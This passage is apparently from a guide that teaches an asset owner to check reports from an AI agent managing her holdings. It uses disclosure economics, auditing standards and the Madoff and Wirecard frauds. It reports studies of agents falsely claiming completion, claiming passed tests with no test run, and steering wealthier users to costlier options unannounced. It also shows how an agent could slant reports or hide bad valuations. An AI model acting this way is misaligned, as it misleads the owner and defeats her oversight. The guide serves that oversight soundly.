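An agent may also fail to pass instructions on to its subagents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had agents build software by delegating the coding, and in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent) the main agent knew a required field name but never passed it on. The true rate may be higher, because this count excludes names passed on too late. If the agent knows that the owner wants every debt listed but asks its subagents only for "a summary of each company", they may never look up the debts.

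Much of the loss comes from building each summary on the last one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds.

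Liu then let whoever wrote the note read the full record of all earlier rounds, keeping the limit of 300 characters. On the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1-sol and 82 percent for GPT-6-astra, but only 40 percent for a weaker model. The games were artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work are the same size, but the explanation should still apply to real work. A rule that takes several rounds to see is not in any single note because nobody has noticed it yet, and the observations that would reveal it are lost at each handover.

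A tenant might pay three days late in January, six in February and ten in March. Each delay is too small to mention in a monthly summary, so an agent that writes the quarterly report from those summaries will miss the trend. The owner should require the agent to write each report from the underlying records, including those from earlier quarters.

### Dashboards that the agent fills in

A dashboard that the agent fills in is still the agent's own report, although its fixed fields and constant updates make it look more objective than a written summary. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how accurate such entries are. Agents handled simulated customer-service cases and had to end each message with one of four labels to show whether they were gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. The researchers derived the correct label from the state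 of the simulated system.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled the stage of their work correctly more than 90 percent of the time before they acted and 87 to 89 percent of the time after they finished, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, more than four fifths of the wrong labels named a stage the work had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. After the researchers removed some formatting that their software rejected, GPT-6-astra's labels were right every time mid-task but only 48 percent of the time after it finished, and those errors all named an earlier stage. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of cases hardly ever gave a label.

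A dashboard with these errors would more often be out of date than falsely optimistic. But in another test, with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 percent, although no more of the task was done. An owner's agent could similarly send refinancing papers to a lawyer and mark the refinancing "complete" while the old loan is still running and due in three weeks.

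Better prompts did not generally solve the problem. A reminder improved accuracy by at most 9 percentage points, while the accuracy gap between unfinished and finished work was 29 to 89 points for most models. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent information about the task where it exists.

The owner can define each status on the dashboard as an event that leaves a record. "Refinanced" could mean that the new lender has released the money and the old lender has confirmed repayment. Software can copy balances directly from the bank, so the agent doesn't need to enter them. Every field should show where its value came from and when it last changed, because a $400,000 balance from this morning may call for a different decision than the same balance from five weeks ago.

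### Writing the specification

The owner should start from her decisions, since asking what she would like to know produces an endless list. For each decision, she can describe two states of the holdings that would lead her to act differently, then require an entry that separates them. Her list might begin like this:

| Decision | States the report must separate | Required entry |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more cash? | No debt, or debt close to a lender's limit | Every loan, guarantee and pledge, with the lender's limit and the current level |
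| Step in at a property company? | All six doing slightly better, or five doing well and one failing | Rent, cash and mortgage payments for each company separately |
| Look for a new tenant? | Largest tenant staying, or leaving | Notices received, late payments and leases ending within a year |
| Stop a deal? | Contract with a stranger, or with her brother-in-law | Every dealing with anyone on her list of related people and businesses |
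| Restrict the agent? | Payments from the proper accounts, or from tenants' deposits | Every payment from an unusual account and every breach of a limit |

She should fix these fields before the period starts. The agent can then collect the records as it goes, and it can't choose the fields once it knows which of them look good. If she wants to change a field midway, the next report should show both the old version and the new one.

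Exceptions, debts and *related-party dealings* (transactions with people or businesses connected to the owner or the agent's managers) belong in the report regardless of size. A minimum dollar amount works for repairs, but a guarantee may cost nothing to sign and still put millions at risk, and the 30,000-dollar contract with her brother-in-law matters because of who he is. She has to define exceptions narrowly. If 1 percent of her 40,000 transactions counted, the report would need 400 entries and she would stop reading them. The report could show the number of exceptions of each type on the first page and list them all in an appendix.

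Each figure should link to the records behind it, and each total should open into parts that add up to it. For statements about results, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a link to the action that verified the result. When they checked a sample of claims by hand, they found a report that all tests had passed, though the log contained no test run. Similarly, a record of six payments to an insurer shows that the agent paid, but the owner needs the insurer's confirmation to know that all six companies are covered. Statements that something did not happen need a different check. If the agent reports that it made no payments from the tenants' deposits, the link should open every transaction on that account.

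Finally, the agent must be free to enter "not checked". If a field allows only "yes" or "no", an agent that hasn't looked can't answer truthfully. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a required format made one model much more likely to pass off failed work as success. "No claims against the company" and "nobody has looked for claims" also call for different decisions, so they need different entries, and a blank could mean either. Each "not checked" should include a reason and a planned date for the check, since an agent could otherwise use it to avoid tedious work. If the same field stays unchecked for two quarters, the owner can ask someone else to look.

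Before adopting the form, she or an adviser can fill it in for a few invented disasters. If it looks the same with and without a disaster, it needs another field. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) addresses a similar question about automated controllers, which is whether all the states that produce the same observation can share the same next steps.

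### What a fixed format cannot catch

A form covers only the decisions that someone thought of. Walsh's rule assumes that the possible actions and their payoffs stay fixed, but the owner's circumstances change. If she decides to move abroad, she may need to know what each asset originally cost, because selling could trigger tax. Four years of reports that were adequate for her old decisions won't include those costs. The agent can look them up in the records if she required it to keep them.

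A form also can't make the agent understand something it has missed. Liu asked agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. On the ten games where passing on notes had lowered GPT-6.1-sol's score most, the ledger scored 1.57 out of 5, against 1.65 for an ordinary note of the same length. Longer notes raised the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. If tenants in three buildings all work for the same struggling factory, for example, each company's page can be correct and complete while a box headed "emerging risks" stays empty because the agent hasn't made the connection.

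The specification should include free space for odd facts that fit no field, such as an unexplained letter or a payment that arrived twice. The agent still decides what counts as odd, so the owner can't rely on this space to catch everything. Each time she adds a problem to her list of those she learned of from others, she should check whether any field would have shown it. If none would, she can add one for the next quarter. If a field did cover it and the agent entered "none", changing the form won't help, and she needs to compare the entry with a record the agent didn't write.

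## Spotting a report that is true but slanted

Fixed fields still leave the agent some choice in how it calculates their values. It could measure "return on securities" from January or from the last low point, before or after costs, and with or without the shares it has already sold. Each of those figures would match the records, so the owner has to spot selective framing in other ways.

### One quarter, two true reports

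Suppose the holdings are worth 20 million dollars on 1 July, including 9 million in the brokerage accounts. By the end of September, the agent has sold shares that were worth 1.5 million in July for 1.2 million and left the proceeds in the accounts. The shares it kept have risen from 7.5 to 7.8 million. Trading costs and fees came to 45,000 dollars, so the accounts are now worth 8.955 million, up from a low of 8.5 million on 12 August.

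One of the three private companies is hard to value. Investors last bought its shares eighteen months ago, at a price that would make the owner's stake worth 2 million dollars. The stake would be worth 1.4 million based on the current stock market prices of similar companies. The other holdings keep their value, and 40,000 dollars of rent after costs goes into cash.

The agent could describe this quarter in either of two ways:

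| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| All holdings | Steady at 20.0 million | Down 3.0 percent to 19.4 million |
| Shares | Current positions up 4.0 percent | Brokerage accounts down 0.5 percent after costs |
| Against a share index that rose 3.0 percent | 1 point ahead | 3.5 points behind |
| Also mentioned | Accounts up 5.4 percent since 12 August | Loss of 300,000 on shares sold |
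| Private company | 2.0 million, at the last price investors paid | 1.4 million, by comparison with listed companies |

The 600,000-dollar gap between the totals comes entirely from how the agent values one company. For the shares, most of the difference comes from those the agent sold. The accounts lost 0.5 percent after costs and broke even before costs, but they appear to have gained 4.0 percent if the agent leaves out the shares it sold. The agent could also have changed the benchmark. If a bond index fell 1 percent over the same months, the accounts beat it despite losing money.

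The unfavourable report may also be slanted. Any account of the owner's return should include the costs and the sold shares, but the valuation is a judgement. The price from eighteen months ago is real but old, while the listed companies have current prices but may not be very similar, so an honest report would give both values. The agent could choose among 96 versions of the quarter by picking one of four start dates, one of three indices and one of two valuation methods, and by deciding separately whether to leave out the costs and the sold shares.

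### Why silence should reveal bad news

A classic argument in economics implies that the agent would gain nothing by leaving out bad results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples a box holds and may keep quiet about the number, but cannot lie about it, since anyone can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

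Suppose every seller keeps quiet and buyers pay for 50 apples, the average. Any seller with more than 50 would do better by saying how many he has. Once those sellers have spoken, buyers know that a silent seller has 50 apples or fewer, so they pay for about 25. Now everyone with more than 25 has a reason to speak, and the process repeats until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent. Vague statements fail for the same reason. As Grossman points out, "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. An owner who reads that a building is "at least 80 percent let" should likewise assume that it is 80 percent let.

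Milgrom (1981) proves the result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with many pieces of data. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds data only if that leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the full truth would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high for some products unless they are too low for others. The salesman would never accept an estimate that is too low, so none are too high either, and he conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

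The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. An owner who reads a two-page report on 40,000 transactions can't tell whether the agent is holding something back.

Milgrom also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report only the most favourable ones. Suppose the owner has 60 shares whose returns are spread evenly between −20 and +20 percent, and the report has room for five. The average return is zero, but the best five will have gained about 18 percent on average. A sceptical reader would correctly conclude that the other 55 did no better than the worst of those five, but couldn't tell whether they were up 15 percent or down 20.

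### When the agent may have nothing to disclose

If a report gives no value for a private company, the agent may be hiding a bad valuation, or nobody may have valued the company. An agent that is hiding a bad valuation can use the second possibility as an excuse. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company earns. Later models use the paper's idea that outsiders don't know whether the manager has anything to disclose.

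Suppose one stake could be worth anything between 0 and 1 million dollars, with all values equally likely. With probability *q*, the agent has no valuation. If it has one and wants the owner's estimate to be as high as possible, it will disclose values above some cutoff *t* and hide the rest. When she sees no value, she has to average over two cases. Either there is no valuation, which has probability *q* and an average value of 1/2, or the agent is hiding one, which has probability (1 − *q*)*t* and an average value of *t*/2. At the cutoff, the agent does equally well by disclosing or hiding, so *t* must equal her estimate:

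*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

The solution is *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If the agent lacks a valuation half the time, it hides every value below about 0.41 million. The cutoff falls to about 0.31 million if it lacks one a fifth of the time, and to about 0.09 million if it lacks one only once in a hundred times. The argument about apples holds fully only when *q* is zero.

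The less often the agent lacks a valuation, the more likely it is to be hiding one that is missing from its report. If it lacks a valuation half the time, the chance is 29 percent. If it lacks one a fifth of the time, the chance is 55 percent. In both cases the owner's estimate is right on average, but she can't tell a nearly worthless stake from one just below the cutoff.

Disclosure may also cost something, such as an appraiser's fee. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines such a cost with Dye's uncertainty in a model where values have no lower limit. It finds that a cutoff exists however large or small the cost is. If the cutoff were very low, readers would attribute silence almost entirely to an inability to disclose, so hiding bad news would be worthwhile.

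The owner needs to let the agent report "not checked", but that entry can also hide a bad valuation. If she sets valuation dates in advance, she can ask about any value that is missing when due.

An agent that can hide bad outcomes may also make worse investments, according to *Disclosure and Choice*, a theoretical study by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018). Suppose an agent can choose between a deal that will certainly be worth 500,000 dollars and one that will be worth either 980,000 or nothing, with equal chances. The risky deal is worth less on average. The owner expects the agent to take the safe deal. She relies on the agent for proof of the outcome, which it has only half the time, and she assumes 500,000 when it shows her nothing. If the agent secretly takes the risky deal, it can show her 980,000 a quarter of the time and otherwise stay silent, so her estimate averages 620,000.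 She would eventually learn to expect the risky deal and adjust her estimate, but she would still own the worse investment.

### How people read silence

In practice, people tend to be too trusting when information is left out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. An owner who gets four reports a year, and may never learn what was missing from them, has little chance to become more sceptical through feedback.

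In the example of the private stake, suppose the agent lacks a valuation half the time, and the owner keeps her estimate at 500,000 dollars whenever it reports no value. An agent that wants a high estimate will then hide every value below 500,000. The stakes it reports no value for will be worth 417,000 on average, so she will overvalue them by an average of 83,000.

### Choosing the test

An agent can also slant its report by choosing which test to run, even if it reports the result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but can decide what to investigate. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if her estimate reaches 50 percent.

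The same numbers apply to an owner deciding whether to continue a trading strategy. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is sound, and she will continue if the chance is at least 50 percent. With no further evidence she stops, and with a perfect test she would continue 30 percent of the time. An agent whose goal is to keep the strategy running can raise that to 60 percent by using a lenient test that passes every sound strategy and three in seven unsound ones. Of 100 such strategies, all 30 sound ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A strategy that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being sound, which is just enough for her to continue.

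This owner knows exactly how the test works, and her 50 percent estimate is correct, but following the test does not make her right more often. If she had stopped every strategy, she would have been right about the 70 unsound ones. By following the test, she is right about the 40 she stops and roughly half of the 60 she continues, which also makes 70. If she required 75 percent confidence instead, the agent could let through only 10 unsound strategies, and she would approve 40 in total.

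A real owner usually doesn't know the rule. She reads that the strategy "passed its historical test" but not how the agent chose the historical period or how many periods it tried. Suppose the agent runs the lenient test on three independent periods and mentions only a pass. About 81 percent of unsound strategies will pass at least once, so the chance that a strategy reported as passing is sound falls to about 35 percent. An owner who still believes the chance is 50 percent will continue when she should stop.

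The model assumes that the agent has an exact list of possible states of the world and can choose any test. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, expects that defining such a list would be practically impossible in most cases. So the 60 percent is not a forecast of how often a real agent would win approval. But the example is still a reason for the owner to choose the test herself, before the agent has seen any results.

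### Whether an AI agent has a reason to slant

A seller wants a high price and a prosecutor wants a conviction, but an AI agent's motive for slanting a report is less clear, since it earns no bonus for pleasing the owner.

A report may be slanted because of *approval-seeking*, a learned tendency to produce what readers like. Training that rewards apparent success could also teach this tendency, if the people who grade a model's answers prefer flattering ones to duller but more useful ones. An owner who replaces an agent after two gloomy reports and keeps one that sends cheerful reports is also selecting for cheerful reports, however the agents were trained.

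A model can change the emphasis of a text without having any stake in it, so even a loyal agent's reports may not be balanced. A sceptic could argue that such an agent has no interest in a high estimate and will try to give the owner an accurate picture if she asks for one, and that a habit of flattering people in conversation need not carry over to quarterly accounts. This is a good objection to applying the disclosure models directly, since they assume a sender who wants a particular response.

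Studies of AI summaries have measured such changes. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 systems and found that larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed the news more often than smaller ones. The smaller models often framed it less than human writers did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear angle. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) checked whether summaries kept the framing of the original text. For Amazon product reviews, the most common change, from positive to neutral, occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo, and in 21 percent of those by the small model Phi-3-mini.

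These models toned down praise, which is the opposite of flattery, but they were summarising strangers' reviews. An agent describing its own trading might behave differently. The models are also several generations old. The two studies are good evidence that summaries can shift emphasis even when the writer has nothing to gain, but they don't show whether agents flatter their owners.

The owner therefore shouldn't always assume the worst about a missing figure. If the agent leaves out valuations for reasons unrelated to their size, her estimate for the private stake should stay at 500,000 dollars when one is missing. If the agent withholds low valuations to look good, and has no valuation at all half the time, her estimate should be about 410,000. She can learn which estimate is closer by checking what the missing values later turned out to be.

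### A bias that shows only in comparison

AI agents' recommendations provide stronger evidence of slant without a motive. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which agents recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. They tested 13 models on 32 invented users, whose requests did not mention income. One user, for example, needed to attend a meeting in Chicago. The agents chose from the same 200 options at the same prices, and only the personal information available to them differed.

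Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 198 dollars for flights and 284 dollars a month for insurance. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost 85 dollars more for wealthy users but only 51 dollars less for poorer ones. Even without a stated income, the agents could infer wealth from emails about other matters.

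A wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, so a higher price alone doesn't show that the agent served her badly. Good advice takes the client's circumstances into account, so not all such differences are bias. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that when users mentioned economic worries such as inflation or recession, the model recommended saving about 4 percentage points more and holding 2 points less in shares, as standard theory would suggest.

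That defence fails when the user has asked for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to poorer ones. The gap was about 20 dollars for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can afford. The agents usually didn't mention that a cheaper flight was available or that the user's wealth had affected the choice.

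No single user could have discovered this from her own recommendations, because she would have seen real flights with correct prices and sensible reasons. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared users. They do not claim that the agents had intentions. The users were invented and each trial was a single exchange, so nobody knows how far the bias would extend to an agent that has managed someone's property for a year. But that agent would have exact information about its owner's wealth. It might buy expensive insurance for her six property companies and report every premium accurately.

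A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest". When users set a maximum price, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking the agent's access to financial information also largely removed the gap. Blocking other information, such as employment, usually did not, and sometimes widened it.

For a large purchase, the owner can try the researchers' comparison herself. She gives the same specification to a fresh copy of the agent that has no access to her accounts or email, and describes the buildings without saying who owns them. If the copy's choice is much cheaper than the original agent's, she should ask what the extra money buys. She should repeat each request a few times, since answers can vary by chance.

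### Tests for the reader

The simplest protection is to fix the measures, along with the fields, before the quarter begins. For the brokerage accounts, she could require the returns since 1 July and since the start of the year, compared with one named share index. Both returns would be after all costs and include investments already sold. The agent could then still mention the 5.4 percent gain since August, but below the 0.5 percent loss.

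She can also ask the agent to describe the same data under rival framings, with one page for someone who wants to keep the current strategy and another for someone who wants to replace it with an index fund. The differences matter if they would change her decision. If she has no plans to sell the private company or borrow against it, it may not matter much whether the stake is worth 2.0 or 1.4 million dollars. But suppose the stake secures a loan of 700,000 dollars and the lender's limit is 40 percent of the stake's value. The loan is at 35 percent on the first valuation and 50 percent on the second, so she needs to find out which valuation method the lender uses.

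Whenever the agent recommends something, it should also give the strongest case against its own conclusion. A general warning that "markets may be volatile" is useless. If the agent recommends keeping the trading strategy, it should include the 300,000-dollar loss and the shortfall against the index in the case against, and state what result would make it recommend stopping. When something later goes wrong, she can check whether the agent had warned of it.

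An agent arguing against itself is still a weak substitute for an opponent, because it has all the information but no interest in winning the argument. In *Disclosure and Choice*, adding a challenger who wants the observer to think less of the project makes the agent's choice efficient only when the agent and the challenger have equally good access to information. If the challenger has better access, the agent becomes too cautious.

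Finally, she should compare reports across periods. With eight quarters side by side, she can easily see any change of start date, index or valuation method. She should also check that every position listed in one report appears in the next, marked as held or sold, with its gain or loss. In the invented quarter, this check would have exposed the missing 300,000 dollars immediately.

The same comparison helps with missing valuations. With three private companies, the agent owes her twelve valuations a year. Suppose three are missing and all three companies are later found to have lost value. If half of all valuations are falls and the gaps are unrelated to value, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of slant. If the same thing happens for three years, making nine falls out of nine, the chance is one in 512, and she should stop assuming the gaps are unrelated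 to value.

These tests can expose a misleading choice of figures but not a wrong figure. If the agent recorded the share sale at 1.4 million dollars instead of 1.2 million, both framings, the counter-case and every later comparison would repeat the mistake. She could find it only by checking the broker's statement.

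## Getting records that the agent does not write

The broker's statement would show whether the shares sold for 1.2 or 1.4 million dollars, because the broker handled the sale and the agent cannot edit the broker's records. But if the agent downloads the statement and posts it on the dashboard, the owner is relying on the agent again, this time to pass on the right document, complete and unaltered. Auditors have the same problem with company managers, who write the accounts and hold most of the documents that support them. Auditing standards therefore cover both who made a record and how it reached the auditor.

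### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, gives a general ranking of reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them.

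The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, ranks evidence similarly. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), the New Zealand version of a companion standard, quotes that ranking. It includes the rule that evidence is more reliable in documentary form, so a lender's letter is treated as more reliable than a phone call.

The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for that evidence's poor quality. If the owner doubts the sale price in the agent's report, ten more pages from the agent won't resolve the doubt.

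Auditors get evidence directly by writing to the bank, lender or customer themselves, which they call *confirmation*. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply, so that nobody at the company can intercept or change either. A reply from an unexpected address is a warning sign. The request can state a balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. XRB warns that people may agree to a stated figure without checking it, while blank requests may get fewer replies. Auditors can also ask the recipient to reply only if something is wrong, but PCAOB regards this as much weaker evidence, since silence might just mean that nobody read the letter.

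Companies now often forward outside records to their auditors as electronic files. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such a file came from and how the company handled it, and to test either the file for changes or the company's controls over it. A bank statement on the agent's dashboard is likewise an outside record passed on by the party being checked.

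The US rules are strictest about cash. If a third party holds it, the auditor must confirm the balance or read it directly from the holder's records, a requirement the PCAOB introduced with AS 2310. The international standard on confirmation, ISA 505, is looser. It does not set out when auditors must confirm anything, according to *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English accountants' institute, ICAEW.

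The international rules may change soon. In August, the board that writes them proposed a revised ISA 500 (IAASB, 2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the end of 2027.

### What a manager's word can prove

Auditors still ask managers for a signed letter about the accounts. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard on such letters, requires the people responsible for the accounts to state that they have prepared them properly, recorded all transactions and given the auditor all relevant information. The letter counts as evidence, but it is never enough by itself for any matter it covers, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence the auditor needs.

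The letter is necessary because some facts depend on what the managers know or intend. Even after checking a thousand documents, an auditor cannot infer that the managers have handed over everything relevant, so the auditor has to ask. There may also be little evidence of the managers' intentions beyond what they say, as in an older PCAOB standard's example of a company that plans to close a line of business. A signed statement then records what they claim to intend.

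If managers refuse to sign the letter or change its wording, that can alert the auditor to a problem. If other evidence contradicts the letter and the auditor cannot resolve the conflict, XRB requires the auditor to reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and the reliability of everything else they have said.

The owner can ask her agent each quarter for a similar statement that it has listed every account, debt, guarantee and pledge it knows of. If she later finds an unlisted account, the agent cannot reply that she only asked about the main ones. For plans, XRB suggests checking whether the managers carried out their earlier intentions. This check matters for AI agents too, because coding agents in a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich abandoned over a quarter of their planned steps.

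An agent's statement probably deserves less weight than a manager's, because a manager may lose a career over signing a false letter and an agent has no career to lose. XRB also notes that having to put a claim in writing may make managers think about it more carefully. An AI agent already writes everything down, so the person overseeing it should not expect the same benefit unless she also tells it to search the records before it answers.

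### Madoff and Wirecard

Bernard Madoff's firm managed its clients' money, claimed to hold their shares, and printed the statements that listed those shares. By late 2008 the statements showed about $65 billion. When Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009, he told the court that he had never bought the securities and had put the clients' money in a bank account, which he used to pay anyone who asked for a withdrawal. A client who compared every trade confirmation with the monthly statement could have found that they agreed, because the firm produced both.

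The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined Madoff's firm several times. Its inspector general concluded in a 2009 report that a simple inquiry to any one of several outside parties could have shown that Madoff was not trading on the scale he claimed. One of them was the central depository where US brokers keep their clients' shares. Madoff told the inspector general that he had given investigators his account number there in 2006 and expected them to catch him within days.

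Wirecard, a German payments company, seemed to have the separation that Madoff's clients lacked. It reported 1.9 billion euros in escrow accounts, supposedly managed by a trustee at outside banks. For years its auditor, EY, accepted documents that came through the trustee and the company instead of getting confirmation from the bank itself. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks named in the latest documents said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents were false. On 18 June the company announced that EY lacked sufficient evidence for the 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. Four days later it said that the money probably did not exist.

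Madoff's clients had no independent source of records, and Wirecard's auditor had no direct access to one. Both cases were frauds, but a loyal agent could leave the owner just as badly informed by forwarding last quarter's statement or shortening a file to fit the dashboard.

The owner avoids Madoff's arrangement as long as firms that the agent does not control have *custody* of the assets, meaning that they actually hold them. At present the brokers hold the securities and the agent only gives instructions. If the agent proposes moving the securities to a cheaper firm, she should check for herself that the firm exists and has a licence, then open the account in person. To avoid Wirecard's problem, she needs to find each bank's phone number herself, because a number from the agent's contact list might not reach the bank.

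### Where the outside records are

For the 9 million dollars in listed securities, each broker keeps a record of positions, trades, fees and loans against the account. The owner needs her own login, which the agent must not have, and her statements should go to an address the agent can't access. An agent that pays her bills probably reads her email, so it can get to anything in her usual inbox before she does. The brokers can't tell her about an account the agent has opened at a third firm. A routine statement may not show that the agent has pledged the account for someone else's loan, so she should ask each broker about pledges in writing.

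Cash is the easiest holding to check. When confirmation fails, the PCAOB accepts viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website as verification, and the owner can do that in minutes. She should also ask each bank for a list of all accounts and loans in her name or her companies' names, because the agent's report may omit some.

Anyone can look up how much crypto an address on a public blockchain holds. The lookup doesn't show who controls the address, so the agent could list a stranger's. To test control, the owner can choose a small odd amount, such as 17.43 dollars' worth, and have the agent send it from that address to one of hers. This shows that the agent could move the coins that day. It doesn't rule out that someone else can move them too, or that the agent has promised them to a lender. If the coins are on an exchange, she has to rely on what the exchange reports, as with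 any custodian.

Several parties hold records of the rental property, which is worth 4 million dollars. The land register usually shows which company owns each building and often which mortgages it carries. The lender knows how much is still owing and whether the company has broken the loan's terms. The insurer can confirm that all six companies have cover. Tenants know their rent, their deposits and whether they have given notice. The owner learns more by asking tenants an open question, such as "What deposit did you pay, and to whom?", than by asking them to agree with the agent's figure.

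An agent may advise the owner against contacting a lender because the agent is negotiating a new loan. XRB lists ongoing negotiations and legal disputes as common reasons managers give for refusing to let auditors send a confirmation request. The auditor must then look for evidence that the reason is valid and find another way to check the balance. The owner could likewise ask for the lender's last letter about the negotiation, then look up the mortgage payments on the bank statement.

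These records don't show what a building is worth, so she also needs an appraiser, whom she should choose and pay herself. When a company hires the expert, the PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether the company could influence the expert's judgement and to test the data the company supplied. Even an honest appraiser who works from the agent's list of rents will repeat any error in it.

The three private companies, worth 5 million dollars, are the hardest to check. A share register or the other shareholders can confirm that she owns her stakes. But if the agent also runs a company, it may write that company's accounts, so she needs to check them with the company's bank, its outside accountant or a co-investor. She can't determine from outside records whether the stake in the earlier example is worth 2.0 or 1.4 million dollars, but she can confirm that investors paid the old price.

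### Debts and promises that leave no trace

Confirming that a reported asset exists is much easier than finding a debt that nobody has reported. Auditors call the first a test of *existence* and the second a test of *completeness*. The owner can test existence by looking for each item from the agent's report in outside records, but to test completeness she has to start from the outside records and check that each item appears in the report.

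Some debts show up this way. An unexplained payment of 2,100 dollars on the third of every month may be interest. A guarantee is harder to detect, because the agent can sign one without moving any money, and no account will change until the borrower fails to pay. The PCAOB tells auditors who are confirming cash to consider asking the same bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees. The owner should include these questions in every letter to a bank. Each bank can report only its own dealings, though, and she can't write to a lender she doesn't know about.

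A *side agreement* is a separate promise that changes the terms of the main contract. For example, a tenant's lease might require five years at 6,000 dollars a month, while an email from the agent promises that the tenant may leave after one year. Inspecting the signed lease would not reveal that promise. Auditors sometimes ask the other party to confirm that no side agreement exists, and the PCAOB suggests considering this for complex or unusual transactions where the terms carry a significant risk. She could ask her largest tenant and the buyer of any building for the same confirmation.

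Prevention works better than checking for promises that no record would reveal. The owner can tell her banks and brokers that only her own signature binds her to a loan, pledge or guarantee, and limit the agent's legal authority accordingly. Depending on the law, a stranger might still hold her to a promise that the agent appeared entitled to make, so some risk remains. She still needs the agent's quarterly statement, because in some cases only the agent would tell her about such a promise.

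### Separate accounts, notices and logins

Retail trading platforms already offer some of these protections. According to Finder, Robinhood gives an AI agent a dedicated account that the customer funds separately, and it sends a phone notification for each trade. Its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. Coinbase uses an isolated sub-account, where the customer can limit the capital, asset types and trade sizes. Webull connects the agent directly to the main brokerage account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate account for the agent.

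A separate account limits what the agent can lose in ordinary trading, as long as the agent cannot borrow or draw on other accounts. The broker also sends a notice at the time of the trade, so the customer does not have to wait for the agent's report. But nobody at the broker has judged whether the trade was sensible. Finder found that all the platforms leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect.

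The owner couldn't read a notice for every trade. If only a tenth of her 40,000 transactions were trades, she would get about 300 notices a week. Where the platform allows it, she would do better to ask for notices only of large trades, withdrawals, new payees and any change to her contact details.

She also has to decide how the agent logs in. In October 2026, Axios reported that some customers had given AI agents their banking usernames and passwords, and that agents appeared to have exceeded their users' instructions. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters on 22 October that major US banks were blocking such agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and that the banks'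 measures differ.

Morgan Stanley blocked third-party agents from its platforms, although it said it had seen no rogue ones there. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase moved to block outside agents that use customers' credentials. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as calling it "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" to let in just any outside agent. The Blaze (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for the mistakes of any agent they let into their accounts.

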